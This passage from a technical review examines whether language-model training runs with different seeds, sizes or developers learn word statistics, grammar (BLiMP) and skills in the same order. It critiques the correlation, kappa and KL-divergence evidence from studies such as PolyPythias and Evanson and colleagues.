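Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, extended the study of single tokens to larger models, including one with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They compared the same tokens in three runs with different seeds. In the examples they give, each token's loss stays high, drops over a short stretch of training and then levels off, and the drop comes at a similar time in each run. They don't report a correlation for this comparison, so it is hard to judge how typical the examples are. On average, the 1.5B model learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a few preceding words before those that need a long context. It learned books, papers and general web text earliest and code last.

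Wang and colleagues do give a figure for two small models trained on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths. One model saw all the lengths equally often, while the other saw mostly short expressions. The researchers ranked 5,955 test examples by when each model learned them, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. By the same conversion as before, the models would have learned about 84% of pairs of examples in the same order. But the wide range of lengths makes a high correlation easier to obtain, and the rankings agreed less on examples that the models learned late. The comparison also leaves out the other 4,045 test examples, for which the drop in loss fell outside the recorded part of at least one run, so it can't show whether both models eventually learned the same examples.

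### From single words to five-word sequences

An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. A 1-gram model uses only the overall frequency of each word. A 3-gram model predicts what comes after "one of" by counting which words followed "one of" in its training text. Language models don't store such counts, but early in training their predictions resemble those of n-gram models, with n increasing as training continues.

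Chang and colleagues generated text from their checkpoints. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens were "the", commas or periods. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the texts contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the models mostly produced coherent sentences. The models' surprisals were most similar to those of a 1-gram model at about step 1,000, then to those of 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models in turn.

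The four models in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* also approached 1-gram and then 2-gram predictions before moving away from them. They followed word frequency even where it made their predictions worse. During the 1-gram stage, the LSTM predicted the word "lollipop" worse than random guessing would, because guessing gives every word the same probability, while a model that follows frequency gives a rare word much less. GPT-2 and BERT also went through the 2-gram stage, even though they start with random codes for each position in the text and so have no built-in reason to favor neighboring words.

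Michaelov and colleagues carried out the broadest test of this sequence. They analyzed 1,418 checkpoints from 81 runs, which included the Pythia and PolyPythias runs, from 14M to 12B parameters, and the Open-GPT2 and Parc runs. They tested the models on about 78,000 words, each in a web sentence that appeared in neither training corpus, so the models could not have memorized the sentences.

For each word, they calculated n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5 by counting sequences in the model's own training corpus:

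P(word | context) = count(context + word) / count(context).

If the full sequence never occurred in the corpus, they removed the first word of the context and multiplied the resulting probability by 0.4, repeating this until they found a match. They then correlated the logarithms of these probabilities with the language model's log probabilities at each checkpoint.

In all the models, whether transformers, Mamba or RWKV, the correlation with 1-grams peaked first, followed by 2-grams and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell. The fall matters because the five sets of probabilities overlap, so a model that moved toward 5-grams could have grown more similar to all of them at once.

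### Three phases

To separate the overlapping statistics, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a linear regression at every checkpoint:

log P(model) = β₁ log P(1-gram) + β₅ log P(5-gram) + βₛ S + constant.

S measures how similar the word is in meaning to the words before it. They calculated it from fastText word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning. They put all the variables on the same scale so that the coefficients are comparable. Each coefficient shows how strongly the model's predictions vary with one statistic when the other two are held constant. For example, β₁ is positive if the model gives higher probabilities to more common words when their 5-gram probabilities and S are the same.

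The coefficients changed in three phases:

| Phase | Single-word frequency (β₁) | 5-gram probability (β₅) | Similarity to context (βₛ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply from about zero | Dips slightly below zero | Rises |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | May dip briefly |
| 3 | Levels off above zero | Levels off | Stays positive |

The regression fitted best at the end of the first phase, when it explained 86% to 98% of the variance in predictions, depending on the model. This share then fell as single-word frequency lost influence, but it stayed at or above 50%, even in the largest models. It was below 50% only at the very start of training, before the models had learned word frequencies. The results were almost the same on about 39,000 further words. They also barely changed when the n-gram counts came from the corpus that the model had not been trained on, so the phases don't depend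 on details of one collection of English text.

Different seeds gave nearly identical results. The main exceptions were the first ten steps of the small Pythia models and one unusual checkpoint in an Open-GPT2 345M run. From step 80 onward, the predictions of any two of the 18 Parc runs had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether or not the runs shared a seed or an architecture. These runs therefore learned to predict words at the same points in training, as well as in the same order.

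Much of that correlation could come from the simple statistics alone. Suppose the same weighted sum of the three statistics explains 90% of the variance in each of two models. Their predictions would then correlate at about 0.9 even if the remaining 10% were unrelated. A correlation of 0.93 shows that the runs share these statistics, but is much weaker evidence that they agree on anything else.

### The same phases at different times

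The timing was much less regular outside the Parc runs. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones. For example, the regression explained at least half of the variance by step 256 in Pythia-14M, by step 128 in Pythia-31M and by step 64 in the larger Pythia models. In the Open-GPT2 runs, however, the 117M models entered the phases before the 345M models. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but this result shows that larger models don't always enter the phases earlier. Pythia models of different sizes also differ in learning rate and shape, which may account for some of the difference in their timing.

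The number of training tokens doesn't explain the timing either. Each training step for the Open-GPT2 and Parc models uses a quarter as many tokens as a step for Pythia, so if models entered each phase after a fixed number of tokens, these models would need about four times as many steps as Pythia. Michaelov and colleagues found that they generally needed fewer steps than Pythia, and therefore less than a quarter as many tokens.

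The runs of Chang and colleagues were early by this measure too. Their 1-gram stage peaked at about 33 million tokens, which is how much text a Pythia model is trained on in its first 16 steps. These groups of models differ in batch size, training text and other settings, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters. Whatever the cause, the step or token count at which one developer's model enters a phase is a poor guide to when another developer's model will enter it.

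Models of different sizes go through the phases in the same order but at different times, and smaller models don't move as far through the sequence. Smaller models ended training with a higher coefficient for single-word frequency and a lower one for 5-grams. Their predictions correlated with 5-grams about as well as those of larger models, but remained more strongly correlated with 1-grams and 2-grams. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to rely less on these simpler patterns.

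### From word statistics to skills

The sequence from 1-grams to 5-grams is an easy test of whether runs share an order. It has only five stages, and they overlap heavily, since every 5-gram contains a 4-gram. Several theories also predict that models learn simple statistics first. The step count roughly doubles between most of the checkpoints, so the analysis can't reliably separate stages that come closer together than that. The regression also describes average behavior over thousands of words, so two runs could have the same coefficients even if one predicted medical terms better and the other sports terms.

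Michaelov and colleagues note that benchmark scores also mostly rise after models have learned 5-grams, but they leave open whether learning 5-grams is necessary. The largest Pythia models begin to outperform the smaller ones on benchmarks during the third phase, when the three statistics explain the least about their predictions. The regression therefore probably misses most of the abilities behind those scores.

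There is almost no evidence about this later period for Mamba and RWKV, because the Parc models are small and their runs are short. In the five longer GPT-2 runs, predictions from different seeds were most similar at the 1-gram stage, before the models could write a coherent sentence, and then became less similar for a time.

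## Do runs with different seeds learn grammar in the same order?

Runs with different seeds learn English grammar in a similar order, but the order varies considerably. In the largest direct comparison, two runs typically learned about 77% of pairs of grammatical abilities in the same order. Runs often learn abilities of similar difficulty in different orders, and models lose some abilities they seemed to have learned.

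### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

Most studies of this question use BLiMP, a benchmark that Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 tests, each with 1,000 minimal pairs. In one pair, the model should give "Raymond is selling this sketch" a higher probability than "Raymond is selling this sketches". BLiMP works even on very early checkpoints because the model doesn't have to follow instructions or write an answer. Adults score about 96%, and guessing scores 50%.

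A model can pass some of the tests without learning any grammar. In one, the grammatical sentence always contains a word like "her" and the ungrammatical one a word like "herself". *Fifty shapes of BLiMP* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2024) points out that "her" is much more common (about 27 times as common in one large collection of web text), so a model could pass by using only word frequencies. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) tested a 1-gram model, which uses only word frequencies. The model got every pair right on seven of the 67 tests and every pair wrong on eight. Since language models learn word frequencies first, runs with different seeds should score high on the same tests and low on the same tests before they have learned any grammar.

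### Similar scores at the same step

Choshen and colleagues trained four small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia and books, changing only the seed. At each checkpoint, they correlated the models' accuracies across all 67 tests. The correlation was zero at the start and very high by step 10,000, when the models were still poor at predicting text. It stayed high for the rest of training. Changing the training text to web pages, news or film subtitles made models less similar than changing the seed did, but this difference shrank as training went on.

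The small models and a larger GPT-2 also tended to get the same individual sentence pairs right. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is well above the kappa of about 0.5 that van der Wal and colleagues found between seeds on multiple-choice questions.

Choshen and colleagues concluded that grammar learning is roughly one-dimensional, meaning that a model's average score is enough to predict which tests it does well on. When they compared a small model in training with a fixed checkpoint of the larger one, their scores correlated most when the two had the same average. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, reports that finished models rank in much the same order on every BLiMP phenomenon, mostly because some are better at syntax in general.

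However, correlating scores at one step is weaker evidence for a shared order than correlating acquisition times. Suppose that two runs take the same 60 tests. Both always score 100% on 20 of them and 20% on another 20. On the last 20, accuracy jumps from 50% to 90% at some point, but the two runs make these jumps in unrelated orders. Halfway through, when each run has made ten of the jumps, the expected correlation across all 60 tests is 0.89. This correlation comes entirely from tests on which neither run improves. The example is plausible because Choshen and colleagues found some tests on which accuracy was almost perfect from the start and others on which it fell to nearly zero. Only an almost perfect correlation at every checkpoint would guarantee that the runs reach a given accuracy on the tests in the same order.

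### Forty-eight runs

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models with different seeds on a small set of Wikipedia articles. Every 100 steps, they gave the models 96 tests from BLiMP and two other benchmarks. They defined a test's acquisition time in each run as the step at which its smoothed accuracy reached 90% of its final value. They ranked the tests by acquisition time and correlated the rankings for all 1,128 pairs of runs. The average correlation was 0.743, which means that two runs would learn about 77% of pairs of tests in the same order if acquisition times follow a normal distribution.

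Evanson and colleagues used a permutation test to check that this agreement wasn't due to chance. They shuffled one of the two rankings in every pair, which destroys any real agreement, and recalculated the average correlation. They did this 1,000 times, and the result was always below 0.743 (p < 0.001). But even very weak agreement would have passed this check. With 64 tests in the ranking and 1,128 pairs of runs, the average shuffled correlation has a standard deviation of only about 0.004, so a real average of 0.02 would have been significant.

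The ranking leaves out 32 of the 96 tests because it includes only those on which all 48 runs finished above 50%. This keeps unlearned skills from tying for last place and inflating the correlation, but the rule excludes a test even if 47 of the runs learned it. The figure of 0.743 therefore describes the order of the abilities that all the runs share, and doesn't measure whether every run learns the same ones. Many of the failures were probably due to the small amount of training text, since a larger GPT-2 model trained on about 200 times as much scored above chance on 93 of the 96 tests.

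The acquisition times also depend on a relative threshold, which can fall below chance. If a run finishes a test at 55%, the threshold is 49.5%, which is lower than guessing would score, so the model appears to learn the test at once. Evanson and colleagues suspect that this explains some odd results, such as the models learning to match a verb to its subject in a simple sentence among the last abilities, but passing a test of long-distance questions among the first. If the same tests end up near 50% in every run, they may also come early in every ranking, which would raise the correlation without any shared learning.

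Evanson and colleagues also asked whether models finish learning one ability before they start on the next. They divided the 64 tests into early, middle and late groups. In all three groups, 95% of the tests were improving within the first 300 steps, but at different speeds. Some of this early improvement may have little to do with grammar. The models at first favored plural verbs, which raised their scores where the plural was correct and lowered them where it wasn't. Still, the models didn't have to finish learning the early abilities before they started on the late ones.

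### The comparison with children

Evanson and colleagues then compared the models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children between 18 months and 6 years old. Earlier research had divided these children's learning into three stages, starting with simple sentences, followed by questions such as "What did you see?" and then relative clauses such as "the boy that I saw". Evanson and colleagues matched each stage with one test of subject-verb agreement, which they counted as learned when a model's accuracy passed 55%. In 46 of the 48 runs, the model learned the three tests in the same order as the children reached the matching stages.

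If each run's order had been random, only about eight of the 48 would have matched. This is strong evidence that the runs share an order for these three tests. It is much weaker evidence that models learn like children, because any single order of three items has a one in six chance of matching the children's order by luck. Extra runs don't make a lucky match less likely if they all share the same order. A test's place in the order also depends on the criterion. Agreement in simple sentences comes first of the three when the threshold is 55%, but it was among the last of all 64 tests when the threshold was 90% of the final score.

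The models also hadn't learned the grammar of relative clauses. They could often choose the right verb by matching it to a nearby noun, which works whenever that noun and the subject are both singular or both plural. When one was singular and the other plural, the models never did better than chance on relative clauses. The acquisition time for this test therefore marks when this shortcut began to work.

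### Looking for grammar inside the model

Van der Wal and colleagues also measured how much linguistic information the models' internal vectors contain, across the ten seeds at each PolyPythias size. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the model's vector for each token. They used seven tasks: parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, names, semantic categories, sentiment, topic and coreference (which words refer to the same thing).

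An ordinary probe can learn to label even random vectors, so a high score doesn't prove that the model has organized the information in a useful way. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore used a minimum-description-length probe. Imagine sending the correct labels to someone who already has the model's vectors. You could send a classifier, followed by corrections wherever it is wrong. The total length of the message is the description length, or codelength:

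codelength = cost of the corrections + cost of describing the classifier.

The first term in the training loss is the probe's cross-entropy, which grows when the probe gives the correct labels a low probability. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's weights are from a simple default in which most are near zero. If the model represents parts of speech clearly, a simple probe can label them with few errors, so the message is short.

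The researchers joined the results for all seven tasks and all checkpoints into one long series per model and correlated the series between model sizes:

| Measure | What it captures | Average correlation between sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | How accurately the probe predicts the labels, with rare labels counting as much as common ones | 0.99 |
| Codelength ratio | The codelength compared with that of an untrained model (lower is better) | 0.98 |
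| Subspace angle | How much the probe changes between successive checkpoints, from 0° to 90° | 0.94 |

Macro-F1 and the codelength ratio both start to improve around step 1,000 and mostly level off around step 10,000, at every model size. This is good evidence that the models share the broad timing. It is much weaker evidence that they learn grammar in the same order, because curves that all rise in the same window are highly correlated regardless of their order within it.

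Suppose two models are tested on eight tasks at 20 checkpoints. Both score 0 on every task at the first nine checkpoints and 1 at the last nine. At the two in between, the first model scores 0.6 on four tasks and 0.4 on the other four, and the second model's scores are reversed. The models learn the two groups of tasks in opposite orders, yet their scores across checkpoints have a correlation of 0.99. The correlation would be even higher if final scores differed between tasks in the same way for both models.

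The subspace angles roughly follow the learning rate, which at every model size rises until about step 2,000 and then falls, so shared training settings could account for much of the 0.94. All three correlations compare model sizes, so they don't measure how well seeds agree. Ranking the tasks by when each reaches half of its improvement would be a more direct test, but with only seven tasks, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.41.

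Even if probing shows the same order across seeds, the models' behavior might not follow that order. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that across 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, how well probes could recover syntax did not explain accuracy on BLiMP.

### Abilities that fade or swap places

An acquisition time makes sense only if a model keeps an ability once it has learned it. Bunzeck and Zarrieß examined all 67 BLiMP curves for six Pythia models and four small models of their own. They judged that 22% of the Pythia curves and 27% of the others fell during training or never settled. Averaging related tests often hides these curves, because one may rise while another falls. The same test tended to have a similar curve in different models, but each model had only one seed. An alternative is to find the checkpoint where a model's behavior changes most clearly, which can date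 the loss of an ability as well as its gain. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) does this for BLiMP with a statistical method called change-point detection.

Agreement on the order is also weaker when the tests are similarly difficult. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained 60M models with three seeds for 2,000 steps. They excluded 19 BLiMP tests that the models learned almost immediately and 27 on which accuracy never reached 80%. After further screening, they kept five. The table gives the step at which the models reached each accuracy on sentence pairs whose key phrase, such as "this sketch", had not appeared in the training text:

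| Test, with the correct form and the error | 70%, one seed | 80%, same seed | 80%, median of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun: "this sketch", not "this sketches" | 500 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Verb form: "Paula references", not "Paula reference" | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Subject form: "The students perform", not "The student perform" | 700 | 800 | 800 |
| Irregular verb: "The mushroom went bad", not "gone bad" | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
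| "There is soon to be", not "There is willing to be" | 800 | 1,400 | 1,100 |

Determiners and nouns tie for first at 70% but come fourth at 80% in the same run. In the median of the three seeds, they come second. Only 127 pairs remained for this test, so the standard error at 80% accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points, and noise could explain some of the change in rank. At 80%, verb forms come first and "there" sentences last in both columns, so the ends of the order seem more stable than the middle. One of the three seeds never reached 80% on subject forms, though it might have with more training.

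Muckatira and colleagues also found that models usually took 100 to 900 fewer steps to reach 80% on pairs whose key phrase had appeared in the training text. When a model appears to learn a rule therefore depends partly on which phrases were in its training text. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained with different seeds can even end up with different grammatical rules for forming questions.

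### Grammar before meaning?

Several recent studies compare broader abilities, which should be easier to put in order. *CxMP* (2026) tests whether models understand meanings that depend on the form of a sentence. In OLMo-2 7B and 13B, scores on this test kept improving from about 10 billion tokens until the end of training, while BLiMP scores improved mainly early in training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* reports a similar order in Pythia and OLMo-3. The Pythia models' preference for correct word forms leveled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, but their internal vectors for words didn't settle until after 100 billion. This comparison is less convincing because it measures how similar each vector is to its final version, and that similarity has to be highest at the end of training, no matter when the model learned what the word means.

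*Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) tests meaning in another way, by checking whether GPT-2 models prefer the right verb in a sentence over others of similar frequency. The models, trained with five seeds per dataset, reached high accuracy only when the test sentences came from the same kind of text as their training data. When a model seems to learn verb meanings could therefore depend on the kind of text used to test it.

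There is less evidence from other languages. *Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs* (2026) compares small models whose first language was English, German, Basque, Persian or Swedish. On tests of English grammar, all five scored highest on word forms, from 72% to 79%, when they read ordinary spelling. These English scores don't show whether models learn the grammar of Basque or Persian in a similar order.

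## Can runs pass through the same stages and still behave differently?

Runs that differ only in seed can reach the same stages of training at about the same steps and end with similar scores, yet answer many individual questions differently. They also differ in how they predict rare words, and in the smallest models these differences last until the end of training. Occasionally a run goes wrong, as two of the ten PolyPythias runs at 410M parameters did.

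### Similar scores, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the PolyPythias runs on eight benchmarks. On four of them, including the reasoning test LogiQA, every model did about as well as guessing. Larger models scored higher on the other four, which were ARC Easy and SciQ (science questions), PIQA (everyday physics) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). On these, models of the same size scored alike across seeds, apart from the two faulty runs. Between about step 10,000 and step 100,000, accuracy fell at every size except 410M. Earlier work attributes such declines to small models' internal vectors having too few dimensions to support the full range of next-word predictions.

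Average accuracy doesn't show whether two runs get the same questions right. For that, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each model picks each option. If a test has four equally popular options, pₑ is 0.25. A kappa of 0.5 then means that the models give the same answer 62.5% of the time, and a kappa of 0.7 means 77.5%.

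On ARC Easy and SciQ, kappa between each run and seed 0 of the same size peaked near 0.7 at about step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. At that level, two models could each get 60 of 100 questions right but have only 50 of those in common. At 14M and 31M, some of the disagreement may arise because seed 0 had different training data.

The early peak is odd because the models could barely answer the questions at step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the runs were all choosing the same wrong answers, probably because early models rely on word frequencies. The tests count the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, which favors short answers made of common words, and those answers are the same for every seed. Counting shared right and shared wrong answers separately would test this explanation. A shared preference for the first option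 can't by itself explain the peak, because kappa corrects for it.

Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each run with its own final checkpoint. Kappa for this comparison rose to about 0.5 by step 1,000, leveled off until step 10,000 and then rose again until the end of training. So in the later part of training, each run's answers moved toward its final ones without getting any closer to the other runs' answers.

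### Gender agreement and gender bias

The same researchers tracked three measures related to gender. A BLiMP test checks grammatical agreement, such as "Katherine can't help herself" rather than "himself". CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a sentence that expresses a stereotype than to a similar one that doesn't. Simple Co-occurrence Bias measures how often it assigns a higher probability to a male word such as "man" than to a female one in short template sentences.

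The models began to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000, but still scored low at step 1,000. Over the same period, they shifted abruptly toward male words. The preference for stereotypes also rose around this time, but less sharply. Word frequency could explain the shift toward male words, since models favor common words at this stage and English text tends to mention men more than women. The shift is therefore weak evidence about when models learn more complex stereotypes.

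The bias scores varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues doubt that the runs differed so much in bias, and suspect that the tests are unreliable because they have too few items or poorly written ones. If equally biased runs leaned one way or the other independently on each of 300 sentence pairs, their scores would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With several thousand pairs, this variation would mostly disappear, while real differences between runs would remain.

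Fine-tuning with different seeds can also change behavior more than accuracy. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three different seeds. Their scores for cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment) varied slightly more than their scores on the knowledge test MMLU. On some biases, one model scored near zero and another much higher. Averaging over the three seeds gave more reliable scores. A behavior measured in a single run may therefore not be typical of other runs, even if accuracy is stable across seeds.

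### Four phases of agreement

Kappa considers only the answer a model chooses. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that runs give to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two models p and q in the same context is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)),

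summed over all tokens w. It is zero if the models give identical probabilities. If p gives "tea" and "coffee" a probability of 0.5 each, and q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 with natural logarithms.

They defined the convergence of a model as the negative of the expected KL divergence between two runs with different seeds:

convergence = −E[KL(p‖q)].

The closer this is to zero, the more the runs agree. Fehlauer and colleagues estimated it from 4,662 tokens of text, using five seeds at each PolyPythias size, and found four phases:

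| Phase | Steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Barely changes | Almost nothing; all tokens have similar probabilities |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises steeply | Word frequencies |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls steeply | To use the preceding words |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onward | Rises slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest | To make more use of distant text |

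The boundaries are approximate because the step count roughly doubles from one checkpoint to the next. Fehlauer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern on BLiMP sentence pairs. The MultiBERTs showed the last two phases, but they have no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000, so the earlier phases couldn't be seen.

The models' loss fell throughout training, so during the third phase the runs were improving while growing less alike. This can happen if they learn things in different orders. For example, two runs might each give a probability of 0.1 to "Francisco" after "San" and to "Lincoln" after "Abraham". If one run then raises the probability of "Francisco" to 0.9 and the other raises the probability of "Lincoln" to 0.9, each run's average loss on the two phrases falls from 2.3 to 1.2, but the KL divergence between the runs rises from zero to about 1.8. Once both runs have learned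 both phrases, the divergence returns to zero.

The third phase is therefore what we would expect if seeds learned to use different contexts in different orders, or in the same order at different times. But Fehlauer and colleagues didn't measure acquisition order, and other causes are possible. For example, two runs could learn a phrase at the same step but differ in how much probability they give to the right word.

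In the fourth phase, larger models reconverged faster. The smallest models' runs agreed about as much at the end of training as at the start, when they agreed only because none had learned anything. The 410M result may understate the agreement between healthy runs, because one of the five seeds, seed 3, was faulty and is in four of the ten possible pairs.

The learning rate may also contribute to these phases, since it stops rising at about step 2,000, roughly when the third phase ends. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that this initial rise could distort the early results. But the learning rate can't explain everything, because the three smallest models have the same learning rates and still differ in how much their seeds agree.

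The later fall in the learning rate could also make runs look more alike by reducing random movement in the weights. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) avoided this problem in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* by training their own small character-level models for different lengths of time. After an early period, further training barely changed the disagreement between seeds. Some of the slow reconvergence in PolyPythias may therefore come from the falling learning rate rather than from runs learning the same things.

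### Lasting differences on rare words

Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs continued to agree fairly well on common tokens after step 256, but their predictions for rare tokens diverged sharply. By the end of training, the runs agreed less on rare tokens than they had before training.

Runs agreed more on function words, such as "the", "she" and "of", than on content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. A regression that included both frequency and part of speech supported the same conclusions, so this isn't only because function words are common. Even at 410M, the runs agreed no better on nouns at the end of training than at the start. They agreed more on verbs, but less on forms such as "running" and "taken" than on "runs" or "ran".

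The runs agreed closely on tokens they could predict almost with certainty, such as the ending "ptions". For less predictable tokens, the final surprisal made little difference to how much the runs agreed. Questions about science and other facts often depend on nouns and rare words, which may help explain why seeds agree less on these questions than on grammar.

### Why correlations look higher

Other studies found high correlations between seeds. In the five GPT-2 runs of Chang and colleagues, the surprisals of different runs had correlations above 0.95 after step 1,000. These correlations seem to conflict with the results above because correlation measures whether the same words are hard to predict for both runs, whereas KL divergence measures whether the runs give the same probabilities. Both measures show agreement peaking when models rely on word frequencies and then falling for a time.

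Fehlauer and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. Two untrained models both give every token nearly the same probability, so their KL divergence is small, but the slight differences are random and their surprisals have a correlation near zero. In the opposite case, take a 1-gram model, raise all its probabilities to the same power a, and rescale them to sum to 1. The surprisal of each word is now

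new surprisal = a × old surprisal + constant.

The old and new surprisals have a correlation of exactly 1, even though the probabilities may be very different.

Correlations are also high because some words are much harder to predict than others. If the part of surprisal that two runs share has a standard deviation of 4 bits, and each run adds an independent deviation of 0.9 bits, the correlation is 0.95. But the runs' surprisals still typically differ by about 1.3 bits, so one run gives a word about 2.4 times the probability that the other does.

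### Differences in larger models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how quickly disagreement between seeds shrinks as models grow. Their measure is the average loss of the individual models minus the loss of a combined model, which they made by averaging the models' log probabilities. Across the Pythia sizes, this difference was roughly proportional to N⁻⁰·¹⁴, where N is the number of parameters. Making the models ten times as large would therefore reduce disagreement by only about 27%. Disagreement fell even more slowly on tokens hard to predict.

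Their character-level models also suggest that either source of randomness can produce most of the disagreement by itself. Changing both the starting weights and the data order led to only about 4% more disagreement than changing the starting weights alone. In another experiment, the runs shared their starting weights and the beginning of training, then read the remaining text in different orders. The researchers fitted a formula for the share of disagreement lost compared with fully independent runs:

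share lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)⁰·⁴⁴⁵.

By this formula, runs that share the first 0.5% of training still disagree about 92% as much as independent runs do, and runs that share the first half disagree about 37% as much. Fixing the starting weights is therefore not enough to make two runs predict text in the same way.

Runs are more alike in how they distribute attention. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how much attention each token receives in different PolyPythias runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between each run and the average of the other nine was 0.78 at 14M, 0.87 at 31M, 0.91 at 70M, 0.95 at 160M and 0.94 at 410M. The two faulty runs may have lowered the figure at 410M.

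Runs can develop the same internal mechanism at the same time but in different places in the network. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw information from earlier tokens, and measured how much of each head's attention went to the immediately preceding token. The study used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. Heads that specialize in this emerged at around step 1,000 in all the models, slightly earlier in the larger ones. For seeds of the same size, the curves had an average correlation of 0.99.

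But in the 14M models, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. The runs may still have behaved the same, because the same mechanism can often do the same job in either layer. Trott tested no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 50,000, so the analysis would miss any differences in timing during that period.

### Two runs that went wrong

The two 410M runs whose training loss spiked, seeds 3 and 4, were also the only PolyPythias runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Ten 410M runs are too few to show how common such failures are. With two failures in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

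Van der Wal and colleagues studied these failures using training maps, which Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* to compare runs with different seeds. For every checkpoint, the researchers calculate 14 statistics of the model's weights, such as their average size and how much they vary. They then fit a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each checkpoint belongs to one of a few hidden states. Each state has its own typical statistics and probabilities of leading to the other states. The fitted model assigns a state to every checkpoint, and the sequence of states is the run's path through the map. The states describe the weights, so they don't correspond directly to skills.

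Hu and colleagues trained a model from each of 40 random seeds on each of several tasks. On a standard image-recognition task, all 40 runs followed the same path. On modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113), they took different paths, and some runs needed thousands more passes through the data to learn the task. The type of task doesn't fully explain this difference, because the image models also became sensitive to the seed when the researchers removed network features that stabilize training.

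For PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues described training with five states. At the four smaller sizes, every run went through the states in the same order and at similar steps, with standard deviations of at most 3,500 steps. The eight healthy 410M runs also went through the states in the same order, but their timing varied much more. They left the first state at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps.

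The two faulty runs entered the third state too early and never moved from it to the fourth. Instead, they jumped to the fifth state and later fell back to earlier ones. Van der Wal and colleagues call these returns "forks". The runs' accuracy dropped sharply when they fell back, but their paths had begun to differ from those of the healthy runs long before.

The researchers then tested whether maps from small models could predict which 410M runs would do well. They fitted the hidden Markov model to checkpoints from a smaller model size, used it to assign states to the 410M checkpoints, and counted each run's checkpoints in each state. A linear regression on these counts explained 96% to 97% of the variance in final accuracy when the map came from the 31M, 70M or 160M models, but only 18% when it came from the 14M models.

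Most of the variance behind the high figures comes from the two faulty runs. In the regression with the 410M models' own map, the predicted accuracy was 2.8 standard deviations below average for seed 4, 0.6 below for seed 3, and 0.3 to 0.5 above for the other eight. Labeling the two runs as faulty would account for about 74% of the variance in these predictions. Also knowing how far each of the two fell behind would account for nearly all of it, even with no information about which healthy runs did better. The regression also has only ten runs and, in effect, four independent counts, so it would explain about 44% of the variance in accuracy on average even if the counts were unrelated to accuracy. When van der Wal and colleagues used each size's own map to predict its accuracy, the figures were 41% at 70M and 3% at 160M. The maps can identify a failed run, but there is little evidence that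 they can predict which healthy run will do best.

Developers also can't yet use these stages to identify a failing run early. The regression used each run's complete path, and predictions from only part of the path were unreliable until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, by which point a developer would have used 84% of the planned training compute.

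## Do models from different developers learn tasks in the same order?

Models from different developers reach a fixed accuracy level on simple tasks in much the same order, from copying text to multistep arithmetic. The order in which they reach half of their own best scores is far less consistent. Most of the evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who in April 2026 compared models from the Allen Institute for AI, LLM360 and EleutherAI.

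### The implicit curriculum hypothesis

Liu and colleagues propose that pretraining follows an implicit curriculum, meaning that models learn skills in a stable order even though nobody arranges the training text to produce one. They split this idea into three hypotheses. The first is that a model learns a composite task no earlier than any of its component tasks. The second is that the acquisition orders of different models have a rank correlation significantly above chance. With so many tasks, even a weak correlation could meet this standard. The third is that tasks for which a model forms similar internal vectors also have similar learning curves.

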